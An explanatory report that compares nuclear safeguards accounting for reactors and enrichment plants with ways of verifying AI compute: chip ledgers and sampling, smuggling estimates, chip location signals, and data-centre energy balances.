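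Inspectors therefore combine the power limit with other checks. They can use cameras and seals to confirm that nobody has brought in targets or taken them out, or they can compare the operator's data on fuel consumption and spent fuel with the declared operation of the reactor. The composition of spent fuel depends on its history in the reactor. In Kemp's simulation, the uranium-235 content falls from 0.72% in fresh fuel to 0.52% after 2 megawatt-days per kilogram and 0.38% after 4. Fuel that was declared to have produced 2 megawatt-days per kilogram but had actually produced 4 would therefore contain over a quarter less uranium-235 than expected from the records. Inspectors can also measure the fuel's gamma radiation, which depends on the same history, and compare it with a calculated value.

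Small amounts are harder to detect. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm considered it difficult to rule out undeclared production of 2 kg or less a year. They expected wipe samples from the shielded rooms where operators process targets to help, since traces of plutonium are hard to remove. But none of the new methods they described could determine how much plutonium an operator had made.

Small-scale plutonium production can stay hidden for years. Between 1984 and 1990, Libya irradiated several dozen small uranium targets in a 10-megawatt reactor without telling the IAEA, and it extracted plutonium from at least two of them. The quantities were tiny, and the full extent of the program did not come out until 2003. According to PNNL, a US national laboratory, governments studied stronger safeguards for research reactors because they were concerned about such cases, many of which were discovered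 long afterwards. The IAEA was inspecting some research reactors below 25 megawatts less than once a year.

### Separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapon-grade uranium has 90% or more. Modern enrichment plants spin uranium hexafluoride, a gas, in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators connect many of them into cascades. A cascade splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less.

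The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort this takes. For a feed mass F, a product mass P and a tails mass T, with uranium-235 fractions xF, xP and xT:

SWU = P × V(xP) + T × V(xT) − F × V(xF)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is the value function. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so the formula gives the increase in value the plant has achieved. The separative work unit is expressed in kilograms, but it measures effort and can't be weighed.

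Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 4% from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Conservation of total uranium and of uranium-235 fixes the other two masses:

| Stream | Mass, kg | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.0 | 4% | 2.92 | 2.9 |
| Tails | 8.0 | 0.3% | 5.77 | 46.2 |
| Feed | 9.0 | 0.711% | 4.87 | 43.8 |

The work is 2.9 + 46.2 − 43.8, or about 5.3 SWU. If the operator left only 0.2% uranium-235 in the tails, the same product would need 7.4 kg of feed and 6.5 SWU. An inspector who knows the mass and enrichment of all three streams can therefore calculate how much useful separation the plant did without watching the centrifuges.

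An enrichment plant's capacity is a rate, measured in SWU per year. The reference plant in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) has 80,000 centrifuges of 50 SWU per year each. Together they provide 4 million SWU per year, enough to fuel about 30 large power reactors. In the paper's idealized calculation, producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium, or 1,200 SWU from uranium already enriched to 5%.

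One percent of the plant's annual capacity is 40,000 SWU. If the operator could use it in secret, it could produce eight significant quantities from natural uranium, or 33 from uranium enriched to 5%. According to the IAEA's guide to safeguards at enrichment plants, inspectors at some plants compare the separative work implied by the declared uranium with the plant's design capacity. As at the model site, this can expose a declaration that is too high, but it cannot show whether machines with no declared work were idle or secretly enriching uranium.

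### Following the uranium through the plant

To use spare capacity, an operator needs uranium to put through it. If the operator takes declared uranium, the material balance will show the loss if it is large enough. Undeclared feed is harder to detect. An operator could bring in a cylinder of natural uranium that appears in no record, enrich it, and remove both the product and the tails. The declared accounts would still balance because no declared uranium would be missing.

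Inspectors therefore try to make sure no unrecorded uranium passes through the centrifuges. Load cells, a type of electronic scale, can weigh the cylinders continuously while they feed the plant or fill up. Enrichment monitors on the pipes determine how enriched the gas is by measuring its temperature, its pressure, and the gamma rays from uranium-235. Goldston and colleagues explain that together these instruments would let inspectors close balances for total uranium and for uranium-235 in near real time. Making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 8 metric tons of feed, which would be hard to hide from scales at the feed stations, but making it from uranium already enriched to 5% takes only 0.6 tons.

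An operator might avoid the scales by attaching a cylinder somewhere else. To detect this, the IAEA makes unannounced visits to the cascade halls, where inspectors look for new valves, pipes and withdrawal points and may take samples. They also check cylinders at random, aiming to verify at least 20% of the uranium flow.

The uranium balance also has limits. The reference plant makes about 45 tons of 5% uranium a month, and the feed for a year's production contains about 43 tons of uranium-235. At the expected uncertainty of 0.2%, sigma MUF would be about 86 kg of uranium-235. That much would be more than three significant quantities if enriched to weapon grade.

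Goldston and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. The first is that the IAEA would not fully control the load cells, so Goldston and colleagues recommend separate flow meters under IAEA seal. The second is that an operator could announce that part of the plant was closing for maintenance, so that inspectors would expect no flow there, and then reconnect the cascades to produce weapon-grade uranium. If one-eighth of the reference plant were rearranged and the rest supplied it with uranium enriched to 5%, the plant could make 12 significant quantities a month. Goldston and colleagues suggest seals on the ports that an operator would need for the new connections, and detectors for the hydrogen fluoride that forms when uranium hexafluoride leaks into the air.

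### Limiting the machines

Governments can also limit how much capacity exists. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges for ten years and to put surplus machines into storage under IAEA monitoring. At roughly 0.9 SWU each per year, those centrifuges could produce about 4,600 SWU a year. By Goldston and colleagues' figure, Iran would have needed a little over a year to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. Starting from enriched uranium would have shortened that time, and the deal also limited Iran's stock of it.

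The same approach applied to the Arak reactor. Iran agreed to redesign it to use enriched fuel and run at half the power. Before the deal, Ahmad and colleagues had calculated that redesigns of this kind would cut plutonium production to less than 1 kg a year.

Such limits cap what an operator can do between inspections, even if inspectors learn nothing about what the machines did. But someone has to keep checking that the limits hold. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, the IAEA (2025) was still offering to discuss inspectors' access to the damaged facilities. It reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

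### Is there an equivalent of uranium for a chip?

The work done by a reactor or an enrichment plant is not conserved, but it requires uranium. The operator cannot create uranium, and can destroy it only through nuclear reactions that inspectors can calculate. The work also changes the uranium, so if inspectors have access to all of it, they can reconstruct much of what the machine did.

| | Reactor | Enrichment plant | AI data center |
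|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the rate of work | Thermal power | SWU per year | FLOP/s |
| What passes through | Uranium fuel | Uranium hexafluoride | Electricity and data |
| Does it obey a conservation law? | Yes, after correcting for nuclear reactions | Yes | Energy does, data does not |
| Trace of the work | Less uranium-235, more plutonium | Enrichment of product and tails | Heat, and results that the owner can copy or delete |

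The chips correspond to the centrifuges, since both set the rate of work and stay in place. Electricity is the closest match for uranium among the things that pass through a chip. A chip cannot compute without it, and all the energy it supplies eventually leaves, almost entirely as heat. But the heat carries no lasting record of the calculation, and the number of operations per unit of energy varies with the chip and the job. A verifier who measured the heat would be like an inspector who could monitor a reactor's cooling water but never examine the spent fuel.

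Data, such as the weights of a trained model, can be evidence of what a chip did, but no conservation law applies to data.

A verifier would therefore have to make the computation leave a trace. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. For AI, Baker considers mechanisms built onto the chips, and argues that with enough preparation the problems of secrecy, cost and missing precedents would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. This depends on developing mechanisms that are secure and protect the owner's data. They would also have to be working during the computation, whereas uranium-235 burns up in a reactor whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

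The difference between nuclear safeguards and AI compute accounting is smaller for undeclared work. Libya's targets carried a trace of their irradiation in the reactor, but inspectors could not use it until they knew the targets existed. To find hidden feed or targets, nuclear inspectors too depend on scales, cameras and visits while the machines are running.

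## Can AI chips, or their rated speed, be balanced?

AI chips are the one part of compute that an inspector can treat like nuclear fuel assemblies. Each chip is a whole object that somebody makes, ships, installs and eventually scraps, so item accounting applies and the count should balance exactly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, hidden buildings may be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

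### Writing the ledger

A verifier can work out how many chips there are in two ways:

chips that should exist = chips that passed the factory's final test − chips destroyed

chips found = installed + spare + stored + broken + in transit

The first figure comes from records and the second from counting. Exports, sales and installations move chips between owners and places without changing the total.

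At a single site, deliveries and removals take the place of production. Suppose the model site keeps 2,000 spare chips besides its 100,000 installed ones, and 2,200 chips fail during the 90 days:

| Line | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, installed and spare | 102,000 | Previous count |
| Replacements received | +1,800 | Maker's shipping records |
| Broken chips returned to the maker | −1,500 | Maker's receipts |
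| Broken chips destroyed on site | −300 | Verifier watched |
| **Book inventory** | **102,000** | |
| Installed | 100,000 | Sample of positions |
| Spare | 1,600 | Count |
| Broken, awaiting return | 400 | Count |
| **Physical inventory** | **102,000** | |

Meta recorded 419 unexpected faults that interrupted its Llama 3.1 training run over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. It traced 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the memory attached to the chips. These 220 faults amount to one for every 74 chips, a rate that would affect about 9% of the chips in a year if each fault hit a different one. At that rate, the model site would have about 2,200 such faults in 90 days. Some chips work again after a restart or a repair, so the number that leaves the site for good could be much lower.

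This uncertainty makes it easy to hide a theft by reporting the stolen chips as failures. An owner who removes 1,000 working chips could report 3,200 failures instead of 2,200, and a verifier with only Meta's figures could not rule that out. The accounts would balance, as they do when a plutonium plant calculates its waste by subtraction. The verifier should therefore accept a failure only on physical evidence: the broken chip, the maker's receipt for it, or a witnessed destruction.

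Repair complicates this further. A technician can combine parts of two broken servers into one that works, and a chip sent for repair may come back with a new serial number or go to another customer. If the ledger tracks servers rather than chips, someone can swap the chips inside a server without changing the server's identity.

### Where the global numbers come from

The world's ledger starts at the factory. Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit, called dies, on one silicon wafer, and some of them do not work. The share that works is the yield, which manufacturers usually keep secret. If a factory's wafers hold 4 million dies, a yield of 80% gives 3.2 million chips and a yield of 75% gives 3 million. An inspector who counted wafers without knowing the yield could be wrong by 200,000 chips, twice the number in the model site. The ledger should therefore begin with the packaged chips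 that pass the final test. The verifier must also account for the rejects, because a die with a small defect may still work as a slower chip.

Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, contain two dies in one package. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwells in late 2025, he was counting dies. The company had shipped three million packages.

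Public trade records are a poor guide to chip exports. Customs offices classify goods by type and value, and a chip shipped inside a server counts as part of the server. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, notes that the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of the world total. Those imports and domestic production together account for only about half of the chips the country consumed. Manufacturers' shipping records would be much better, if the manufacturers gave them to a verifier.

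Data center owners hold the installation records and rarely publish them. Chips can also wait a long time between delivery and installation. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked power and finished buildings. There is no public figure for how many chips are in storage worldwide, and an owner could claim that chips are in storage for lack of power when they are running somewhere else. That claim is easy to check, though, because stored chips have to be in a warehouse.

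The last line, destruction, is hardly recorded outside the companies concerned. The *AI Chip Sales* database, from the research organization Epoch AI, does not explicitly account for retired chips. Sales have grown so fast that this omission probably has little effect on the total, but the effect will grow as chips from 2023 and 2024 wear out.

### Counting a sample

A verifier does not have to look at all 100,000 chips in the model site. The formula that the IAEA uses for sampling cans of plutonium also works here:

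n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is now the number of chip positions, d the number of missing chips, and β the acceptable chance of overlooking all of them. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, the verifier needs to check 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)), or about 300, randomly chosen positions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty. Each position has a 1% chance of being empty, so the chance that all 300 are occupied is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

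The verifier also has to decide how many missing chips matter. The table compares the sample size with the time the missing chips would need to train a secret model with 10^25 FLOP elsewhere, at 40% MFU:

| Missing chips | Positions to check for 95% detection | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,900 | 79 years |
| 100 | 2,950 | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 300 | 290 days |
| 3,200 | 94 | 90 days |
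| 10,000 | 30 | 29 days |

A diversion large enough to matter within a year is therefore easy to detect, and size is much less of an obstacle than at a reprocessing plant. At a data center with a million chips, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to detect that 1,000 were missing. That is ten times the work, but it is still feasible because counting whole objects adds no measurement error.

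The inspector has to choose the positions randomly and independently, however. Suppose the model site used racks of 72 chips, and the owner had emptied 14 of the nearly 1,400 racks. An inspector who opened five random racks and checked all 360 positions inside would find an empty rack only about 5% of the time. Choosing 300 positions independently would take the inspector to about 270 different racks.

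Equipment found in its recorded position may also not be the equipment that was recorded there. Allen's written testimony to a US House committee cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put those numbers on other equipment. A label is therefore weak evidence. A better check would require the chip to sign a random message with a secret key stored inside it, and to finish a calculation faster than a cheaper chip could.

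Owners can also show the same chips twice by moving them from one site to another between inspections. Nuclear inspectors call this "borrowing" and counter it by visiting several sites at once or sealing what they have already counted. Scher and Thiergart suggest using security cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in their data centers after the first count.

### How well does the world's ledger close?

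Nobody has taken a physical inventory of the world's AI chips, so anyone trying to balance the global account has to estimate both sides. Epoch AI estimates production mainly from financial data. For Nvidia, it splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing products among chip models using comments from earnings calls, then divides each share by an average price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI puts revenue from the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) at about $126 billion outside China, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

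Huang's statement about sales through October 2025 offers a rare check on the method:

| Nvidia chips sold outside China | Company's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The total is very close, but partly because the two errors cancel. This is also the company that publishes the most. For most chips and quarters, Epoch AI's 90% ranges span a factor of about two. Epoch AI also checks its sales figures against supplies of silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, as described in its *AI chip components documentation*. This is a useful second measurement of production, although it too relies on analysts' estimates.

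Epoch AI adds up different chip models by converting them into H100-equivalents, or H100e, based on their peak speeds relative to an H100's. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e. A later report equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The total is certainly higher now, because quarterly sales of capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

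Researchers have located far fewer chips than manufacturers have sold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public information on individual systems and found 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China, but its dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because so little information about Chinese systems is public. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, based on customs records and domestic production, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This estimate covers more chips but shows only which country they are in, not which building.

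Public reporting allows a nearly proper balance for one company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inspected the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The gap is about 50,000 chips, or about 37% of the book inventory. This does not prove smuggling, since chips that are not on racks may be in a warehouse, and the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of how many went to China is zero. But the gap has a definite size, and someone could look for the missing chips, as the Japanese authorities looked for the plutonium at Tokai.

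Trade between countries produces the same kind of shipper-receiver difference. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs data describe chips poorly, so the gap is more useful as a lead for investigators than as a measurement of smuggling.

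### Estimating the smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers brought in anyway, using two methods that should give the same answer.

The first method starts where chips leave legitimate channels. Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this: Megaspeed, and a case in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Epoch AI then lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but considered anything from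 10% to 80% possible. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

For the second method, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. It puts the number of vendors at 38 to 150 for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per vendor usually range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and arrives at a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

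| Estimate of smuggling through 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legitimate channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Another estimate, by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has a median of 452,000 and a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The medians are close, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used the same model for the resale half of its calculation. Some chips probably also appear in both of Epoch AI's datasets.

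Later evidence suggests that the list of reported cases is far from complete. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its own count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

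The smuggling estimate has a large effect on China's total. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. With smuggled chips, the total could be anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100e. In the world total, the smuggled chips would be indistinguishable from estimation error. A 3% error in total production would be as large as the median smuggling estimate, and Epoch AI's error on Blackwell alone was about 460,000 chips, or more than a million H100e.

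As at a large reprocessing plant, the amount that matters in a global chip count is therefore small compared with the error in the total. If 660,000 H100s could work as a single cluster at 40% MFU, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in four and a half days. Smuggled chips are scattered among many owners, but even a small fraction of them could train a large model in a few months. Unlike the plant's error, the error in the chip count comes from missing records rather than the limits of measuring instruments. Manufacturers know how many chips they have shipped, and owners can count their own.

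### Registries and location checks

A registry that listed every chip's serial number, owner and location would remove most of this error. No government runs a public one for the world's AI chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) includes draft regulations for a chip notification requirement. The bill closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025. On December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the act needed before being added to the defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

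The act would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. These would give a verifier very different levels of confidence, because an inspection or a signal can show that a company's records are wrong, while a company's statement only adds to those records.

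The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 has other gaps as the basis for a ledger. It covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but not those in the United States, and it gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text describes on-site audits as "periodic", which does not require them to be random or unannounced. The sampling calculation holds only if the owner cannot prepare the site first.

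A location signal measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip that signed the message must be within 1,500 km of the server. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur shows that the chip is not in mainland China. Slow networks and deliberate delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but never closer.

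The weak point is the chip's key, because smugglers who extract it can use a small computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect location signals to require chips that are better protected against tampering. They also note that, unlike inspections, location signals don't require anyone to enter the data center and may reveal only the chip's general location.

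The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. If that works as intended, part of a chip registry will exist before the law requires it, but a manufacturer that also wants to sell chips will control it.

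### Adding up different chips

So far the model site has only had one kind of chip. Real owners have several, and a simple count would treat an old A100 and a new B200 as equals. Analysts therefore weight each chip by its rated speed. For H100-equivalents, Epoch AI uses the peak rate for 8-bit numbers:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100)

US export rules use a similar measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the rate halves and the length doubles, so the TPP is the same. If a chip handles several number formats, the rules use its highest TPP.

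The Biden administration used this measure for the country limits in its AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts the limit for most countries at 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. If the model site used H100s, it alone would have had twice that number.

Nvidia's published specifications show what these two measures include and what they leave out:

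| Chip | H100e | TPP | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 5,000 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1 | 15,800 | 80 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 1 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 |

The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China. A million H20s count as 150,000 H100e, fewer than 200,000 H100s. But together the H20s could read six times as much data from memory per second as the H100s. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, so the owner of the H20s may well be ahead in inference while the owner of the H100s is ahead in training. The January 2026 rule allowing case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the H200 therefore limits both TPP and memory bandwidth.

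### Why the weighted sum is not invariant

A chip's rated speed depends on choices unrelated to the number of chips, whereas the mass of a quantity of plutonium is the same whatever its intended use.

Number format is one of these choices. Besides the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit rates, Nvidia advertises 4 × 10^15 operations per second for "sparse" 8-bit calculations, in which the chip skips two out of every four numbers because they are zero. The owner of 100,000 H100s could truthfully give the site's peak as 1, 2 or 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Using a single format for all chips would not solve this, because how two chips compare depends on the format. The B300, an updated B200, has the same 8-bit rating as the B200 but is about 50% faster with 4-bit numbers.

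Clock speed and power limits also change the rating. Nvidia rates Blackwell chips in its large racks about 10% higher than the same chips sold separately, at 2.5 H100e instead of 2.3. For the three million Blackwells in Huang's count, the choice of rating shifts the total by about 750,000 H100e, more than the median estimate for all smuggling into China. An owner can also lower a chip's clock speed to save power, and a manufacturer can restrict or unlock functions through firmware, the software built into the chip, so a site's real peak can change overnight even if no chips are delivered.

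Rated speed also leaves out the connections between chips. The H800, another version that Nvidia made for China, had the same rated speed as the H100 but less than half the bandwidth to neighboring chips. Each counts as one H100e, but a large cluster of H800s would lose more time exchanging data in training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* similarly warns that although Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's AI compute in rated speed, it had not necessarily done so in real performance.

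These choices affect growth rates as well as totals. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of how well chips run AI agents, which takes memory and communication into account. By this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the total for the same chips in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

A verifier and a prover could avoid disputes by agreeing on a fixed rating for every chip model. The weighted ledger would then balance whenever the chip count does, but it would not give the verifier an independent check, because it would just be the chip count multiplied by constants. For most purposes, the verifier should therefore keep the count by model as the primary record and calculate H100e or TPP from it when a rule requires them.

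### Holding chips and using them

Even a complete ledger would show who owns each chip but not who uses it. Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers rent the chips they use from cloud companies. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which US export rules have generally allowed. Those chips appear in the ledger of the country where they are located, so a count of the chips in China would miss them. To attribute capacity to users, a verifier would also need the cloud companies' customer records.

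For the model site, a good chip ledger establishes the capacity side of the compute balance. With 300 random checks, the verifier can be fairly confident that at least 99% of the declared chips are there, and therefore that the site had close to 216 million chip-hours available. To rule out extra chips, the verifier would also need the manufacturer's records and a search of the building. But like the count on day 91, these checks don't show how the owner used those chip-hours.

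## Can energy be balanced, and does it reveal how much was computed?

Chips need electricity to compute, and energy is conserved. A verifier can therefore draw up a data center energy balance that closes, as a plutonium balance does. Inferring the number of operations the chips performed from the energy they used is much harder.

### Closing the energy balance

Suppose the verifier draws the boundary around the data center and its batteries, and treats backup generators as outside suppliers. Over any period:

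discrepancy = (opening stored energy + electricity received − electricity sent out − heat removed) − closing stored energy

The energy balance has the same form as material unaccounted for (MUF), with heat as the main shipment. If every measurement were perfect, the discrepancy would be zero, whatever the chips had computed.

If the model site draws 1.4 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the servers, network equipment and cooling, the whole site draws 140 MW and uses about 302 GWh over the 90 days. Stored energy hardly matters, because batteries that could run the site for ten minutes would hold 23 MWh, less than 0.01% of the total.

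The verifier can calculate the heat from the cooling water's flow rate and temperature rise, as the IAEA does at some research reactors. If water carried away all 140 MW and warmed by 10°C, the flow would be about 3,300 kg per second. An error of 0.1°C in the temperature rise would change the calculated heat by 1%, or 1.4 MW. At a real site, some heat also escapes through the air or in evaporated water, so the heat measurement is usually less exact than the electricity measurement.

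Heat is still useful as an independent measurement. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the metered power with the heat a site gives off and with the size of its cooling and electrical equipment. They also suggest searching for hidden cables and unmetered generators. If an unmetered generator supplied 10,000 extra chips, the heat would exceed the metered electricity by 14 MW, or 10%, which even a rough heat measurement would reveal.

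A balance that closes shows that the verifier has found all the electricity, but not what the owner used it for.

### Where to put the meters

Standards bodies sort electricity meters into accuracy classes. A class 0.5 meter may be off by up to 0.5% over most of its normal range, and a class 0.2 meter by up to 0.2%. High-voltage meters are connected through transformers that scale down the voltage and current, and the transformers add their own errors.

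At the model site, a 0.5% error is 0.7 MW, the power used by 500 chips. Over 90 days at 40% MFU, 500 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Most of this error is systematic, so measuring for longer would not reduce the percentage.

The choice of where to measure affects the result more than the class of the meter. Baker and colleagues consider everything from a few standard meters for a whole data center to a separate sensor for every chip:

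| Place | Meters at the model site | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A few | Includes cooling and all other equipment |
| Supply to each server | Thousands | Includes fans, ordinary processors and network equipment |
| Supply to each chip | 100,000 | May require changes to the server's design |

Suppose half of the model site's 140 MW goes to the AI chips and half to everything else. A verifier who knows only the site's total power use must estimate the non-chip half and subtract it. If this estimate is off by 5%, the figure for the chips is off by 3.5 MW, as much as 5,000 chips use by themselves. Metering each server would remove much of that error.

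The meters also need protection from tampering. Baker and colleagues propose sealed packaging that shows if anyone has opened it. To protect the owner's secrets, inspectors could read the devices only on site and under supervision, and the owner could take apart a random sample to check for unauthorized functions. Readings should be frequent or at random times, so that the owner cannot slow the chips down before each one.

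With meters at several levels, the verifier can also check them against each other. The reading at the grid connection should equal the sum of the readings further down, plus the losses in between. Electricity companies have done this for decades.

### Unaccounted-for energy

Electricity market operators call the discrepancy in their balance unaccounted-for energy, or UFE:

UFE = electricity supplied − metered and estimated use − estimated losses

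If 1,000 MWh enters a town's network, customers use 930 MWh and engineers estimate the losses at 50 MWh, then unaccounted-for energy (UFE) is 20 MWh, or 2% of the energy that entered. ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, calculates UFE for every settlement interval, the short period over which it bills for electricity. Its *UFE Analysis Reports* give the annual total and its share of the state's load.

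Losses are counted separately from UFE, but errors in estimating them are a major source of it. About 10% of the electricity in Australia's national market is lost as heat on its way to customers, according to *Loss factors and regional boundaries* from AEMO, the market operator. AEMO estimates these losses using factors it sets once a year, rather than measuring them in each interval. A 10% error in the estimated losses would change UFE by about 1% of all the electricity carried, even if nobody had stolen any.

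The *UFE Reasonableness Exception Report* from ENMAX, a utility in Alberta, Canada, lists other causes: inaccurate meters, possible theft, and errors in estimating when customers used electricity. *UFE principles*, from New Zealand's Electricity Authority, adds data-handling mistakes, missing meter registers, and unrecorded connections, which are the closest of these causes to a hidden room of chips.

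Gas networks keep a similar account, which gives some idea of how large the discrepancy can be. Evoenergy's *Unaccounted for gas* (2025) reports that an Australian network could not account for an average of 2.58% of its gas over four years, up from about 2.49% in the previous regulatory period. Evoenergy attributes the gap to measurement errors, calculation errors and physical losses, but it cannot measure these causes directly. The same percentage of the model site's electricity would run about 2,600 chips. A data center should have a smaller discrepancy, because it has no leaking pipes and its owner can put a meter on every branch.

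Alberta's regulator, the AUC, also uses something like an alarm threshold. Its *Rule 021* sets tolerances for unaccounted-for energy (UFE), including some for particular zones, and ENMAX updates its exception report when a figure falls outside them. Australia's electricity rules require AEMO to report total UFE for each local area, identify its sources, set benchmarks and recommend ways to reduce it, according to AEMO's *Unaccounted for Energy (UFE) Information and Reports*.

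But market operators can bill for a discrepancy without explaining it. AEMO's *Calculation and Allocation of Unaccounted for Energy (UFE)* (2022) divides it among the connection points in an area in proportion to the energy each one uses. This settles the accounts without anyone finding the missing electricity, but an arms inspector can't resolve a discrepancy this way.

Australia's experience also shows how hard it can be to keep meters accurate. Testing a high-voltage meter can require a shutdown, which many large customers have refused or delayed, so a growing number of these meters have never had the required tests. AEMO's *Strengthening Metering Compliance and Improving UFE Allocation Fairness* (2025) proposes that electricity retailers whose customers have untested meters should pay a larger share of UFE, and gives a tenfold weighting as an example. Those retailers would receive no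 credit when UFE is negative.

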